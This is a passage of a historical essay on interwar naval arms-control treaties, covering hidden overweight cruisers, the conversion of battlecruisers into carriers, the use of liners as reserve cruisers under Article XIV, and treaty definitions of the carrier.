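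Observers could suspect that a ship was heavier than declared without being able to prove it, and they could mistake overloading for bad engineering. According to a September 1938 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, many British and American experts had long believed Japan was putting too much armament on slender hulls. The report mentions claims that the cruisers were unseaworthy but still gives their official weight of 8,500 tons.

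The uncertainty lasted until at least 1942. The American sheet from that year gives both the "official" 8,500 tons and an estimate of 14,000, but it keeps the dimensions that had disguised the weight, including a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. At 14,000 tons, the hull would have to fill 88 per cent of the box formed by its length, beam and draught, which would make it the shape of a barge.

Britain got much better evidence about Gorizia by accident. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the cruiser off Spain, and it went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard workers and naval staff there realised it was well over its official weight and told their superiors, according to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised the matter with Italy. An inspector could have discovered the excess weight too, but inspection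 would not have obliged Britain to act on it.

Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the lack of verification "left the door ajar" to violations, and that most of the serious ones came in the 1930s. In the same book, Ernest May recalls that early in the Cold War, sceptics of international control over nuclear weapons cited the naval treaties as proof that arms control needs strict enforcement. The two cruiser cases support the narrower conclusion that visibility was necessary for checking any of these limits, but was enough only where the limit was a simple count. Both navies lied about weight, but neither hid a ship. Cruisers were as visible as battleships, and the same attachés watched both. An attaché could check the list of battleships just by noticing that a large hull existed, but to check a tonnage limit he needed an accurate measurement of the hull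 below the waterline.

### The cruisers that nobody counted

Cruisers were more numerous than battleships, but a treaty could have listed them too, because they were also large ships with names. Disagreement about numbers prevented a limit in 1922, because Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to patrol its empire. Buckley adds that Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, had instructions not to accept a limit but never had to reveal them, because France opposed any numerical limit on smaller ships.

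With battleships frozen, navies turned to cruisers and were soon routinely building them to the upper limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, cites the historian Sadao Asada's finding that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. Britain also started a large programme. The United States followed more slowly; it had eight 10,000-ton cruisers by the end of the 1920s and authorised another 15 in 1929. At the failed Geneva conference of 1927, the British wanted 50 to 70 cruisers, which the Americans thought absurd for a meeting about reductions. Maurer nevertheless judges that this competition was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced.

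Countability made it practical to limit cruisers, but governments still had to want a limit. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to one in 1930, although cruisers were no easier to count than they had been in 1922. Political leaders had settled the Anglo-American quarrel over numbers and, in Tokyo, overridden their admirals. France and Italy had equally countable cruisers but stayed out because they could not settle their own rivalry.

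Countability may also have distracted American leaders from the politics of East Asia. *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control confined to technical limits. Buckley sees a shift from the first kind to the second after 1922. The Washington Conference had dealt with China, the Pacific islands and Britain's alliance with Japan as well as ships. Presidents Coolidge and Hoover later sought naval agreements without political terms. By then, Buckley argues, American leaders treated the 5:5:3 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets as a source of security in itself, and few noticed how far the politics of East Asia had changed since 1922.

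## Conversion between warship types: Lexington, Saratoga, Akagi and Kaga

The treaty's American scrapping table, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, listed 13 unfinished ships and gave the age of each as zero. The US Navy completed two of them, the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, as aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan did the same with two hulls it was due to scrap, Akagi and Kaga. All four carriers served in the Second World War.

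### The ban and its exception

The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with these conversions in two articles. Article XIII banned turning condemned ships back into warships, and Article IX made an exception for carriers. Article IX normally limited a carrier to 27,000 tons, but it permitted each navy two of up to 33,000 tons within its total carrier allowance. "In order to effect economy", a power could make these two from any ships, finished or unfinished, that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

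The negotiators took the ban on reconversion very seriously. A party at war could suspend almost all its treaty obligations after giving notice, but the ban, in Article XIII, would stay in force. On paper, that party could have started any number of new battleships and still not been allowed to rearm an old one it had agreed to scrap.

The treaty also barred carriers from mounting guns larger than 8 inches. If any gun exceeded 6 inches, the ship could carry no more than ten guns larger than 5 inches, excluding anti-aircraft guns, or eight if it displaced over 27,000 tons. Naval Gazing explains that these limits were meant to stop a navy from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling it a carrier.

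The carrier allowances began as numbers of ships. The United States and Britain were each allowed 135,000 tons, which is five carriers of 27,000 tons, and Japan was allowed 81,000, which is three. Newspaper accounts of the session on 30 December 1921, such as Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*, show the smaller navies also bargaining over numbers of ships. Italy's Admiral Acton objected that the proposed tonnage would give his country only one carrier, when it needed two to keep one always in service. France's Admiral de Bon asked for three, two for European waters and one for the colonies.

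### Who wanted the clause

The Americans proposed the exception, and it suited them best. When the conference opened, the US Navy had no carrier in service. Its first, Langley, was still being converted from a collier, which carried coal for the fleet. *Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi, 2021) cites Emily Goldman's finding that the navy's General Board had included at least one carrier in every building programme it had sent to Congress since 1918, and that Congress had authorised none.

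The navy had been considering the battlecruisers as an alternative since early 1921, according to History of War's *Lexington class battlecruisers*. It was also still designing large carriers from scratch. A September 1921 drawing catalogued by Shipscribe, a website on ship plans, shows a 39,000-ton carrier capable of 34 knots. Building that ship would have required a large sum from Congress, which had refused to pay for smaller carriers. The battlecruisers were already under construction and partly paid for.

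Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, attended the conference as an adviser, and Tangredi gives him most of the credit for arranging the allowance. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, proposed the wording. The rule applied equally to five powers but was designed to fit two American ships, since 33,000 tons was the expected weight of each converted battlecruiser. Britain had little use for the allowance because its existing carriers and those under construction already took up most of its permitted carrier tonnage.

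The US Navy's General Board issued its requirements on 17 February 1922, eleven days after the signing. The Naval Historical Center, then the navy's history office, describes a preliminary plan, dated the next day, for a ship with a normal displacement of 38,830 tons, or 33,000 by the treaty's measure. Congress authorised both conversions on 1 July, according to a chronology on HistoryCentral.

### What the Americans kept and what they saved

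Saratoga began as a battlecruiser of 43,500 tons, according to the USS Saratoga Association's *Saratoga IV*. The design had eight 16-inch guns, relatively thin armour and a speed of more than 33 knots. The navy chose Lexington and Saratoga for conversion because their construction was furthest along among six sister ships, but neither was much more than a third complete when work stopped in February 1922.

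Much of the "removal" therefore consisted of changing the plans, since the builders never installed the 16-inch guns or their turrets. They kept the hull, an armour belt 5 to 7 inches thick, the layered anti-torpedo bulkheads, and the machinery, in which steam turbines generated electricity for motors of 180,000 horsepower. On top they built a hangar and a flight deck 866 feet long. They also fitted eight 8-inch guns, the most the treaty allowed on so large a carrier, because the navy's design bureau doubted that aircraft alone were enough armament. Both ships entered service in late 1927, more than five years after Congress approved the work.

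The navy's designers expected the converted ship to be half a knot slower than a carrier designed from the beginning, with 16 per cent less hangar space and a narrower deck at the stern, where aircraft landed. But they also expected it to have better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs.

The expected saving from conversion was modest. The navy estimated that a new carrier would cost $27.1 million, and that converting a battlecruiser would cost $22.4 million on top of the $6.7 million already spent. Conversion would therefore save $4.7 million a ship, or 17 per cent, excluding the earlier spending. Excluding it was reasonable, because scrapping the hull would not have recovered that money. With it included, a converted ship would cost $2 million more than a new one.

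Each ship finally cost about $45 million, which Tangredi says included an overrun of 90 per cent. The overrun was several times the expected saving. A new carrier might also have exceeded its budget, since the navy had never built one, but the 1922 estimates are poor evidence that conversion was cheap. Conversion clearly made it easier to win approval from Congress, which could vote to finish the ships instead of scrapping them.

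### The extra 3,000 tons

The converted ships weighed about 36,000 tons each, 3,000 over the limit. Using half the machinery would have saved the weight but slowed the ships by about seven knots. The navy refused this and relied instead on the rule allowing 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines.

The treaty text names both battleships and carriers, although Tangredi describes this as a rule for battleships that the Americans stretched to cover carriers. The weakness in the American position is that the rule concerned "retained" ships that a navy "reconstructed", and the extra weight was for "existing tonnage". The natural reading is that a navy could strengthen a ship it had already finished. In 1922 Lexington and Saratoga were incomplete hulls on their slipways, and the Americans counted the extra protection as an addition to ships that had never existed without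 it.

No other power challenged this reading, although Goldman considers it a violation. According to Naval Gazing, the US Navy listed the two carriers at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for almost their whole careers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Saratoga V (CV-3)*, the ship's official history, still gives 33,000 tons without the asterisk. The excess was 9 per cent, proportionally smaller than on the Japanese and Italian cruisers of the 1930s. The United States also had a legal argument for its figure, though a strained one, whereas Japan and Italy declared false weights.

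### How a battleship replaced a battlecruiser

The Japanese navy converted Akagi, a battlecruiser, and Kaga, a battleship that it had not originally planned to convert. Somogyi and Blanton make the common mistake of calling both hulls battlecruisers.

Japan first chose to convert Akagi and its sister ship Amagi, battlecruisers of about 41,200 tons designed to carry ten 16-inch guns. On 1 September 1923 the great Kantō earthquake wrecked Amagi on its slipway at Yokosuka. The navy replaced it with Kaga, a battleship of 39,900 tons designed for the same main armament, which the Kawasaki yard at Kobe had launched in November 1921. Article IX allowed the substitution because it let each power convert "any two" of the ships it would otherwise have to scrap.

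Timing also helped. The earthquake struck only fifteen days after the treaty took effect, and Japan had until February 1925 to finish scrapping its condemned ships. If the earthquake had come two years later, Japan might have had no spare hull to convert.

Akagi was a little over a third complete when work stopped in 1922. Kaga was afloat but had no main guns. The Japanese navy kept both hulls, thinned their side armour to about 6 inches and built hangars where the turrets would have stood. Each converted ship had three flight decks, one above another at the bow, and ten 8-inch guns. Because of its original design, Kaga could reach only about 27 knots, against more than 30 for Akagi. Each ship cost about 53 million yen, roughly a ninth of the navy's budget for 1921. Between 1934 and 1938 the navy rebuilt both to carry more aircraft.

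| Ship | Begun as | Designed tons | Construction began | Completed as carrier | Declared tons | Actual standard tons |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lexington | Battlecruiser | 43,500 | January 1921 | December 1927 | 33,000 | about 36,000 |
| Saratoga | Battlecruiser | 43,500 | September 1920 | November 1927 | 33,000 | about 36,000 |
| Akagi | Battlecruiser | 41,200 | December 1920 | March 1927 | 26,900 | probably nearer 30,000 |
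| Kaga | Battleship | 39,900 | July 1920 | March 1928 | 26,900 | probably nearer 30,000 |

Japan declared Akagi and Kaga at 26,900 tons each, just under the normal ceiling of 27,000. It used Article IX to save the hulls but did not claim the larger size the article allowed. The declared weight also entitled each ship to ten heavy guns instead of eight. Later reference works tend to put both ships closer to 30,000 tons. If these figures are right, each ship was heavier than declared and carried two more heavy guns than the treaty allowed at its actual weight.

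### How much of the allowance they used

At their declared weights, Lexington and Saratoga used 66,000 tons of America's 135,000-ton carrier allowance, or 49 per cent. Moffett drew up plans to fill the remaining 69,000 tons with five small carriers of 13,800 tons each.

The navy eventually built a different mix of carriers. Ranger (14,500 tons), Yorktown and Enterprise (19,800 each) left 14,900 tons free, enough for the 14,700-ton Wasp. Had the navy listed Lexington and Saratoga at 36,000 tons each, without the asterisk, only 8,900 tons would have remained, too little for Wasp.

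Two carriers of 33,000 tons would have taken 81 per cent of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance and left 15,000 tons. At the declared 26,900 tons each, Akagi and Kaga took 53,800 tons, or 66 per cent. That left 27,200 tons, enough for one more carrier of the largest normal size. Until 1930, carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the allowance, and Japan first planned Ryūjō to be one of these. If Akagi and Kaga really weighed 30,000 tons each, Japan gained about 6,000 tons by understating them, as much as the United States gained from the 3,000-ton rule.

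The treaty classed carriers that existed or were under construction in 1921 as "experimental". Their owners could replace them at any age instead of waiting 20 years, but only "within the total tonnage limit". Both Tangredi and Somogyi and Blanton write that the experimental status also exempted these ships from the tonnage totals, but it did not. Japan's Hōshō was exempt at first because it displaced less than 10,000 tons. Langley did count, and in 1936, the year work began on Wasp, the US Navy turned it into a seaplane tender.

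### Britain and France

Britain was already converting warships into carriers before the treaty. Eagle had been begun in 1913 as a battleship for Chile, and Furious, a very lightly armoured battlecruiser, had received its first flight deck during the war. In 1924 the navy started converting Furious's near-sisters, Courageous and Glorious, and finished both by 1930. Both were completed ships that had served in the war, but neither was among the 22 capital ships Britain could keep. As carriers they displaced about 22,500 tons each, so Britain did not need the 33,000-ton limit.

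Britain stored the four 15-inch turrets from Courageous and Glorious and fitted them to a new battleship, Vanguard, in the 1940s. The treaty's scrapping rules would have allowed this even for a condemned ship, because they required the owner to remove the guns but let it bring them ashore instead of destroying them.

France converted one battleship, Béarn, begun in 1914, into a carrier. It entered service in 1927, displaced about 22,000 tons and could reach only 21 knots. Italy had the same 60,000-ton carrier allowance as France but completed no carriers.

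### What the large hulls taught

Until the late 1920s, even the strongest supporters of aviation among the US Navy's leaders preferred many small carriers to a few big ones. Moffett argued that a given tonnage would provide much more flight deck if divided among small ships. The treaty strengthened his case by fixing the total tonnage, so every large carrier used tonnage that could have gone to two or more small ones.

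The annual fleet exercises changed many minds. In 1929 Saratoga made a simulated surprise attack on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 it joined Lexington in another on Pearl Harbor. A carrier with a battlecruiser's engines was faster than American battleships, which could steam at about 21 knots, so it could leave the fleet, cover a long distance overnight and launch its aircraft at dawn. But the umpires in 1929 also ruled that the defenders had sunk Saratoga, so these war games were better evidence of what a fast carrier could reach than of whether it would survive.

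The converted ships' size proved as useful as their speed. Their large decks could take the heavier aircraft of the 1930s without constant rebuilding, and officers found room for more aircraft. Ranger, which entered service in 1934, tested Moffett's alternative. Tangredi reports that it cost about half as much as either converted ship, but it was slower, had no underwater protection and at first could not carry torpedo bombers. In the Second World War the navy considered it too vulnerable for the Pacific. By 1931 Moffett himself was telling the secretary of the navy that a larger ship gave more speed, armour and hangar space.

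### Did the treaty speed up carrier aviation?

Tangredi calls the limit of 135,000 tons "a godsend" for American naval aviators. Congress had shown no interest in a carrier fleet of that size, but the navy could now argue that the United States should build up to the limit to keep level with the other powers. Somogyi and Blanton also credit the treaty with a significant part in the carrier's rise. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's Cold War argument that limits on battleships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Bull warned that limiting only long-range nuclear missiles might have a similar effect.

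However, Britain and Japan were both building carriers before the conference met, and the US Navy already had plans for one larger than any it would complete before 1945. The tonnage ceiling also did not oblige anyone to build. Italy used none of its allowance and France used about a third. After 1922 the United States did not begin another carrier until 1931, and Congress did not accept the argument about keeping level and fund the full tonnage until the mid-1930s.

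The treaty limits eventually constrained carrier design too. The American Wasp was small because only 14,900 tons remained in the American carrier allowance. Japan's Shōkaku and Zuikaku, begun after the treaty had lapsed, displaced about 25,000 tons each. Somogyi and Blanton judge that these ships combined aircraft capacity, speed and defensive armament successfully because their designers had no tonnage limit.

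The case that the treaty accelerated carrier development is therefore strongest for Lexington and Saratoga. Without the treaty, Congress might have paid to finish them as battlecruisers, or cancelled them and bought nothing in their place. Conversion gave the US Navy two fast carriers by 1927, when it would otherwise probably have had only Langley, and the navy learned much of its carrier doctrine from them. For other navies, the treaty mostly redirected effort, because it stopped them from using large hulls as battleships and so made those hulls available for conversion. Akagi and Kaga were among Japan's largest carriers, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

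### One military use to another

Battleships, battlecruisers and carriers could share hulls, engines and armour, so a navy could move a ship from one treaty category to another. Moffett also tried to combine cruiser and carrier in a "flying-deck cruiser", with guns forward and a flight deck aft. At 10,000 tons it would have counted as a cruiser and used none of the carrier allowance. In the early 1930s the navy asked for money to build one, but Congress refused.

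These conversions were slow and public. Lexington and Saratoga spent more than five years in the yards after Congress had voted for the work, and a foreign attaché could see that they were becoming carriers. Converting them back would have meant tearing out the hangar and installing heavy turrets, which an attaché could also have seen. Ships could be moved between treaty categories, but mainly where the negotiators had deliberately left room for it.

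All four ships were also military from the start. When drought cut the power supply of Tacoma, Washington, in the winter of 1929–30, Lexington moored there and supplied the city with electricity. Its generators were therefore dual-use, but the carrier as a whole had no civilian counterpart.

Langley, a converted collier, was closer to having a civilian counterpart, since merchant fleets also ran colliers. But it was small and slow, and the US Navy used it mainly to learn how to operate aircraft at sea. Lexington, Saratoga, Akagi and Kaga show that a navy could turn one kind of large warship into another, but not that it could get a large warship from a civilian owner.

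## Liners as reserve cruisers and the treaty rule on merchant ships

Navies had long planned to get cruisers from civilian owners, although they could not get battleships that way. In wartime they took over liners, mounted guns on their decks and commissioned them as warships, known as armed merchant cruisers. Governments were paying shipping companies to build liners with this use in mind well before the Washington Conference.

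### The Cunard agreement of 1903

The best-known bargain of this kind, made in 1903, produced the British liners Lusitania and Mauretania. German ships had held the speed record for crossing the North Atlantic since 1897, according to the University of Glasgow, and a shipping combine led by the American financier J. P. Morgan was buying up British lines. The Admiralty already paid a small subsidy to Cunard, one of the largest companies still in British hands. That subsidy began in 1887 and eventually reached £22,500 a year, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1920), the parliamentary record. The 1903 agreement was far more generous.

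Marine Review's *Position of the Cunard Steamship Co* (1903) sets out the terms. Cunard would build two large ships able to average 24 to 25 knots at sea, and the Admiralty would approve the plans. The government would lend Cunard the cost of the ships, up to £2.6 million, at 2¾ per cent. Cunard would repay the loan in twenty annual instalments and mortgage its whole fleet as security. The government would also pay £150,000 a year for twenty years, on top of £68,000 a year for carrying the mail. In return, Cunard promised to stay in British ownership and to let the government hire or buy any of its ships. According to Hansard (1910), the annual £150,000 came from the navy's budget, at £75,000 for each new ship.

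Most of this money paid for speed. A government committee had estimated that a company would need £110,000 a year to cover the loss from running a 24-knot ship in peacetime, and £149,000 for a 25-knot ship, or £39,000 more for one extra knot. Cunard accepted a smaller annual sum than the committee had suggested, but for twenty years instead of ten. It also gained from the cheap loan, since the committee had assumed borrowing at 5 per cent. If Cunard borrowed the full amount and repaid it in equal instalments, the lower rate would save it about £614,000 in interest. Adding the £3 million subsidy brings the public contribution to about £3.6 million, £1 million more than the largest sum the government had agreed to lend for building the ships.

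A shipping company on its own would have built slower liners, so the navy's needs shaped the civilian ship, and taxpayers paid the extra cost. The Admiralty also wanted the engines and boilers below the waterline, where shells were less likely to hit them, and coal bunkers along the sides for further protection. The design provided positions for twelve 6-inch guns.

### What the navy did with the two ships

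By 1913 the Treasury was describing the subsidy as a payment for the right to hire or buy Lusitania and Mauretania "as armed cruisers" (Hansard, 1913). The navy never used either ship in that role. At full speed each burned up to about 1,000 tons of coal a day, far too much for a ship that had to patrol for weeks. The Admiralty requisitioned Mauretania in August 1914 but soon released it, and from 1915 used it as a troopship and hospital ship.

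Lusitania stayed on the Atlantic passenger run instead of serving as a cruiser. Francis Hyde, a historian of Cunard, describes this as a decision by the company's board, which had to meet its obligations to the government while keeping some passenger and mail services going. A German submarine sank the ship on 7 May 1915, killing almost 1,200 people. The British subsidy helped Germany to defend the sinking. The German government argued that Britain had built Lusitania with public money as an auxiliary cruiser, and it alleged that the ship had guns hidden below deck. The United States, whose port officials had inspected the ship in New York, replied that it was not armed for offensive action.

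### The Hague convention of 1907

Governments had already tried to settle when a merchant ship became a warship. Two Russian steamers had made the question urgent in 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War. Treaties closed the Turkish straits to warships, so the steamers left the Black Sea under the merchant flag, then raised the naval ensign and began stopping neutral ships in the Red Sea. Britain, which owned some of those ships, protested strongly.

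The Hague convention on the conversion of merchant ships, signed in October 1907, set six conditions. A converted ship had to be under the direct authority of the state whose flag it flew and carry the outward marks of that state's warships. Its commander had to be a commissioned officer, its crew had to be under military discipline, and it had to obey the laws of war. The government had to add the ship to its published list of warships as soon as possible.

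These conditions separated naval ships from privateers, which were privately owned vessels that governments had once licensed to attack enemy trade. They also made a converted ship recognisable, at least on paper. They did not limit how many ships a state could convert or how it could prepare them in peacetime. The convention also left open whether a ship could convert to a warship on the high seas, as the Russian steamers had done, because Britain wanted to forbid this and Germany and Russia did not.

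### How armed liners fared in two wars

Conversion could be quick. The Cunard liner Carmania reached Liverpool on 7 August 1914, three days after Britain entered the war, and sailed about a week later with eight 4.7-inch guns. On 14 September it found the German liner Cap Trafalgar, also converted, near the Brazilian island of Trindade. Cap Trafalgar sank after a fight of less than two hours. Carmania was hit 79 times, caught fire and barely survived.

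The two liners were evenly matched, but a liner usually had little chance against a real cruiser, even an old one. Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse, the German ship that had taken the Atlantic record in 1897, became a raider in 1914 and lasted only until 26 August, when the old British cruiser Highflyer caught it off West Africa.

The British navy therefore used its armed liners mainly for work other than fighting warships. The largest group, usually about two dozen ships, patrolled the waters between Scotland and Iceland to enforce the blockade of Germany. They replaced old cruisers that could not withstand the winter weather, and they stopped thousands of merchant ships. Submarines sank 11 of the 17 armed merchant cruisers that Britain lost during the war. Only one, Alcantara, was lost in a gun battle, against a German raider also converted from a merchant ship.

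In 1939 and 1940 Britain again commissioned about fifty armed merchant cruisers. Most were medium-sized liners with speeds of 15 to 18 knots and old 6-inch guns from naval stores. By the end of 1941 submarines had sunk ten of them, surface ships had sunk three, and an accidental fire had destroyed another. Two of the three sunk by surface ships faced opponents they could not hope to beat. The battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau sank Rawalpindi in November 1939, and the heavy cruiser Admiral Scheer sank Jervis Bay a year later.

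Jervis Bay was the only escort of a convoy of 37 merchant ships. Its captain steered straight for the German ship Admiral Scheer, which had six 11-inch guns, while the convoy scattered at dusk. Jervis Bay's guns could not reach Admiral Scheer, and 190 of the liner's crew died. The delay helped all but five of the merchant ships escape. Armed liners were poor warships, but they could do some of a cruiser's jobs and so free real cruisers for others.

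The fastest and largest liners, which had caused the most concern before both wars, mostly carried troops. By 1942 the navy was also turning many of its surviving armed merchant cruisers into troopships.

### Article XIV, phrase by phrase

The negotiators at Washington knew the record of 1914 to 1918 when they wrote the rule on merchant ships. Article XIV of the treaty, as printed with the conference papers of Harding and Hughes, forbids peacetime preparations to install "warlike armaments" in merchant ships in order to convert them into warships. The only exception is "the necessary stiffening of decks" to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

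The rule banned only preparations for conversion, so once a war began, a government could arm as many liners as it liked. The rule could at most make this take longer.

The rule also applied only to work done "in merchant ships", so Britain's stored 6-inch guns were legal. A navy could keep guns, mountings and ammunition in a warehouse beside the dock, assign them to particular liners and train reservists to use them.

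The phrase "warlike armaments" narrows the rule further. High speed, protected engines and extra watertight compartments made a liner more useful to a navy, but none was a preparation for installing guns. The article did not forbid subsidies either. The British government could have signed the Cunard agreement again in 1923, with the same speed requirement and yearly payment, without breaking the rule. The article also did not mention flight decks, and this omission mattered when Japan planned to turn subsidised liners into carriers.

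The words "for the purpose of" make a breach depend on intention. A strengthened deck might carry a gun, a crane or heavy cargo, so an owner accused of preparing for war could offer an innocent explanation.

Finally, the exception permitted stiffening decks, which was the hardest preparation to leave until later. A gun's recoil passes into the deck beneath it, so the deck needs thicker plating and extra pillars below. Builders can add these cheaply during construction, but in a finished liner they may have to tear out cabins first. The article did not limit how many guns a ship's decks could support or how many ships could have such decks. The 6-inch limit matched the guns that British liners had carried in the war. Britain had the most to gain from the exception because it had by far the largest fleet of fast liners.

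Article XI was a stronger obstacle to peacetime conversion. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and exempted large transports and supply ships, but not merchant ships that a government took over in peacetime "for fighting purposes". A navy that commissioned a 20,000-ton liner as a cruiser in peacetime would therefore have acquired a capital ship that the treaty did not list. Britain could still keep a reserve of liners that remained civilian until war broke out.

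### The argument at Geneva

This reserve became an issue in the cruiser negotiations of 1927. At the Geneva conference, which opened on 20 June, Britain proposed to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and to limit all later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The United States wanted a low limit on total cruiser tonnage and the freedom to build large cruisers within it.

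American naval officers noticed that Britain's proposed gun limit was the same as the limit for liners in Article XIV. According to *From 1 June to 1 July* (U.S. Naval Institute *Proceedings*, 1927), Britain had 42 merchant ships capable of more than 20 knots. Naval architects in both countries agreed that these ships could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones. An 8-inch shell weighed about 256 pounds, more than twice as much as a 6-inch shell, and the gun had a longer range. An armed liner would therefore be heavily outgunned by an 8-inch cruiser, but it would have guns of the same size as its opponent's if all new cruisers carried 6-inch guns.

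*American Proposals*, a newspaper report sent from Washington two days before the conference opened, said the American delegates opposed a 6-inch gun limit because guns of that size were "suitable for merchant ships". At Geneva, American experts offered to exempt ships not built for fighting from the limits if their guns were no larger than 5½ inches, half an inch smaller than the guns on Britain's wartime liners.

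Some of the American claims were exaggerated. Proceedings warned that the 6-inch limit would "let in the entire British merchant marine", but most British merchant ships were slow freighters that no navy would have used as cruisers. The figure of 42 fast ships was more reasonable. It equalled 60 per cent of the 70 cruisers that Britain said it needed, and Britain armed slightly more liners than that in the Second World War. However, most of those liners were slower than 20 knots, so they were not the ships the Americans had counted.

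### The British reply

Admiral Lord Jellicoe, who had commanded Britain's main fleet in the war and was now a delegate, denied that liners had anything to do with the proposal. He based the need for 70 cruisers on geography. A British spokesman quoted in Marine Review's *Naval Parity Is Impossible Without a Merchant Marine* (1927) made the same argument: "Our sea streets are longer than America's; we need more policemen to guard them." Jellicoe calculated that the fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, which made 25 for a fleet of 15. That left 45 to protect trade, of which about 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The other 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, roughly one cruiser for every 2,500 miles.

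In January 1928, after the conference, Graham Bower wrote to The Spectator to answer a correspondent who had reported that American naval circles still held this suspicion. Bower (1928) argued that an armed liner was a large target full of woodwork, and that turning it into a proper cruiser would mean rebuilding the interior. Britain would, he wrote, "destroy a valuable transport or mail steamer to get a bad cruiser". He said the real reason Britain preferred the 6-inch gun was cost. A cruiser with 8-inch guns cost about £2 million and one with 6-inch guns less than half as much, so Britain could afford many more of the smaller type.

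The losses in both wars support Bower's low opinion of liners in battle. But he accepted that lightly armed merchant ships could patrol and stop and search other vessels, which were among the duties for which Britain said it needed so many cruisers. An American planner could agree with everything Bower wrote and still conclude that 42 armed liners would free many British cruisers to fight.

Jellicoe's own evidence also showed that converted liners could be dangerous. At a public session he described the wartime career of the German raider Berlin, an account that Time considered vivid but beside the point. In October 1914 Berlin, a converted liner, had sunk the new British battleship Audacious with mines, which a liner could lay without 8-inch guns or any guns at all.

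### How much the liners mattered to the outcome

Time's *Cruiser Crux* reported that the American delegation rejected the 7,500-ton limit "chiefly" because it would turn more than 40 fast British steamers into potential cruisers. The second reason was a shortage of naval bases. The United States had few places to refuel in the Pacific, so it wanted large, long-range cruisers.

The delegation's private messages suggest that the liners were less important than this. In a telegram of 19 July, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, the chief American delegate, Hugh Gibson, listed the points on which his government could not give way: a total tonnage only slightly above what Britain already had in service and under construction, and cruisers large enough for an efficient battery of 8-inch guns. He did not mention merchant ships. The telegram doesn't give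 reasons for these demands, so fear of the liners may still have been one reason for the demand for bigger guns, but that demand did not depend on it.

The 1930 London treaty is better evidence of whether liners were the main obstacle in 1927. The United States accepted limits of 143,500 tons for its own cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less and 192,200 tons for Britain's. In exchange, it received a larger share of the 8-inch cruisers. Britain gave up none of its liners, and the treaty added no new restriction on them. If liners had been the main obstacle, the United States would hardly have accepted these terms three years later.

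The argument also suited American shipowners. Marine Review, a trade magazine, used the dispute to argue that the United States could not equal Britain at sea without a bigger merchant fleet. As Time noted in August 1927, American naval officials had long worried about liners such as Mauretania because American merchant ships were relatively few and slow. In 1928 Congress offered shipping companies cheap construction loans and generous mail contracts, with higher rates for faster ships, and had the navy review the plans of new ships with conversion in mind. Britain had offered Cunard much the same terms 25 years earlier.

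### Could anyone have checked?

The 1922 treaty provided no means of verifying compliance with Article XIV, and the duty to report new capital ships and carriers did not cover merchant ships.

Even so, foreigners could get aboard a liner far more easily than a warship. British liners docked in New York every week, and customs officers, dockworkers and thousands of passengers could walk their decks. An ammunition hoist or a ring of bolts for a gun mounting would have been hard to hide for long. A government could therefore have checked for the most obvious breaches of the rule without sending inspectors to shipyards.

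Such access could not settle the harder questions. Stiffening is under the deck, behind panelling, and a visitor who found it would still have to judge whether it was meant for a legal 6-inch gun or an illegal 8-inch one. Nor could a visitor to the ship tell whether guns for it were kept in a naval store, which the treaty permitted anyway. Inspection had not settled the earlier dispute over Lusitania either. American officials had examined the ship, but Germany still insisted that it had carried concealed guns.

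Liners are a weak point in the high distinguishability score that Vaynman and Volpe give to ships. Anyone could tell Mauretania from a cruiser in peacetime, but an observer could not tell by looking at the ship how soon it could do a cruiser's work. Carmania needed about a week to be ready. The best evidence of a liner's military purpose was often a public document, such as the Cunard agreement, rather than a feature of the ship.

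### The rule in the 1936 treaty

The second London treaty kept the merchant-ship clause almost word for word. Article 9, in the text published by NavWeaps, raised the maximum calibre of gun for which decks could be stiffened from 6 inches to 6.1, the dividing line between types of cruiser since 1930. The new clause did not bind Japan, which later converted the most liners into carriers.

The rule requiring four months' notice of conversions referred to "a completed vessel", a term broad enough to cover a liner. In peacetime, a government that wanted to convert a liner into a cruiser would have had to announce the plan and then wait many times longer than the conversion of Carmania had taken.

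The notice rule was of little use in a crisis, because a government at war could suspend the treaty. The Admiralty began requisitioning liners, including Rawalpindi, in the last week of August 1939, days before Britain suspended its obligations.

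## Size and speed thresholds and the ships designed to fit beneath them

A treaty that limits aircraft carriers has to define them, and a navy can escape the limit by building ships just outside the definition. The naval powers defined the carrier in 1922 and revised the definition in 1930 and 1936, each time to cover ships that the previous version had missed. Japan designed a small carrier, Ryūjō, to stay outside the 1922 definition. It then built five shadow carriers, which were naval auxiliaries designed in peacetime for quick conversion into carriers. Unlike the convertible liners that Japan also subsidised, these ships belonged to the navy from the start.

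### The definition of 1922

The treaty text at the National Library of New Zealand defines a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons, designed "for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft" and built so that aircraft can take off from it and land on it. A ship had to meet all of these conditions, so a navy could stay outside the definition by keeping the ship to 10,000 tons or less, giving it a second purpose or leaving off the landing deck.

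A small carrier also fell outside the definition of a capital ship if it had no gun above 8 inches. It was then grouped with cruisers and destroyers, so on paper a navy could have built any number of 10,000-ton carriers.

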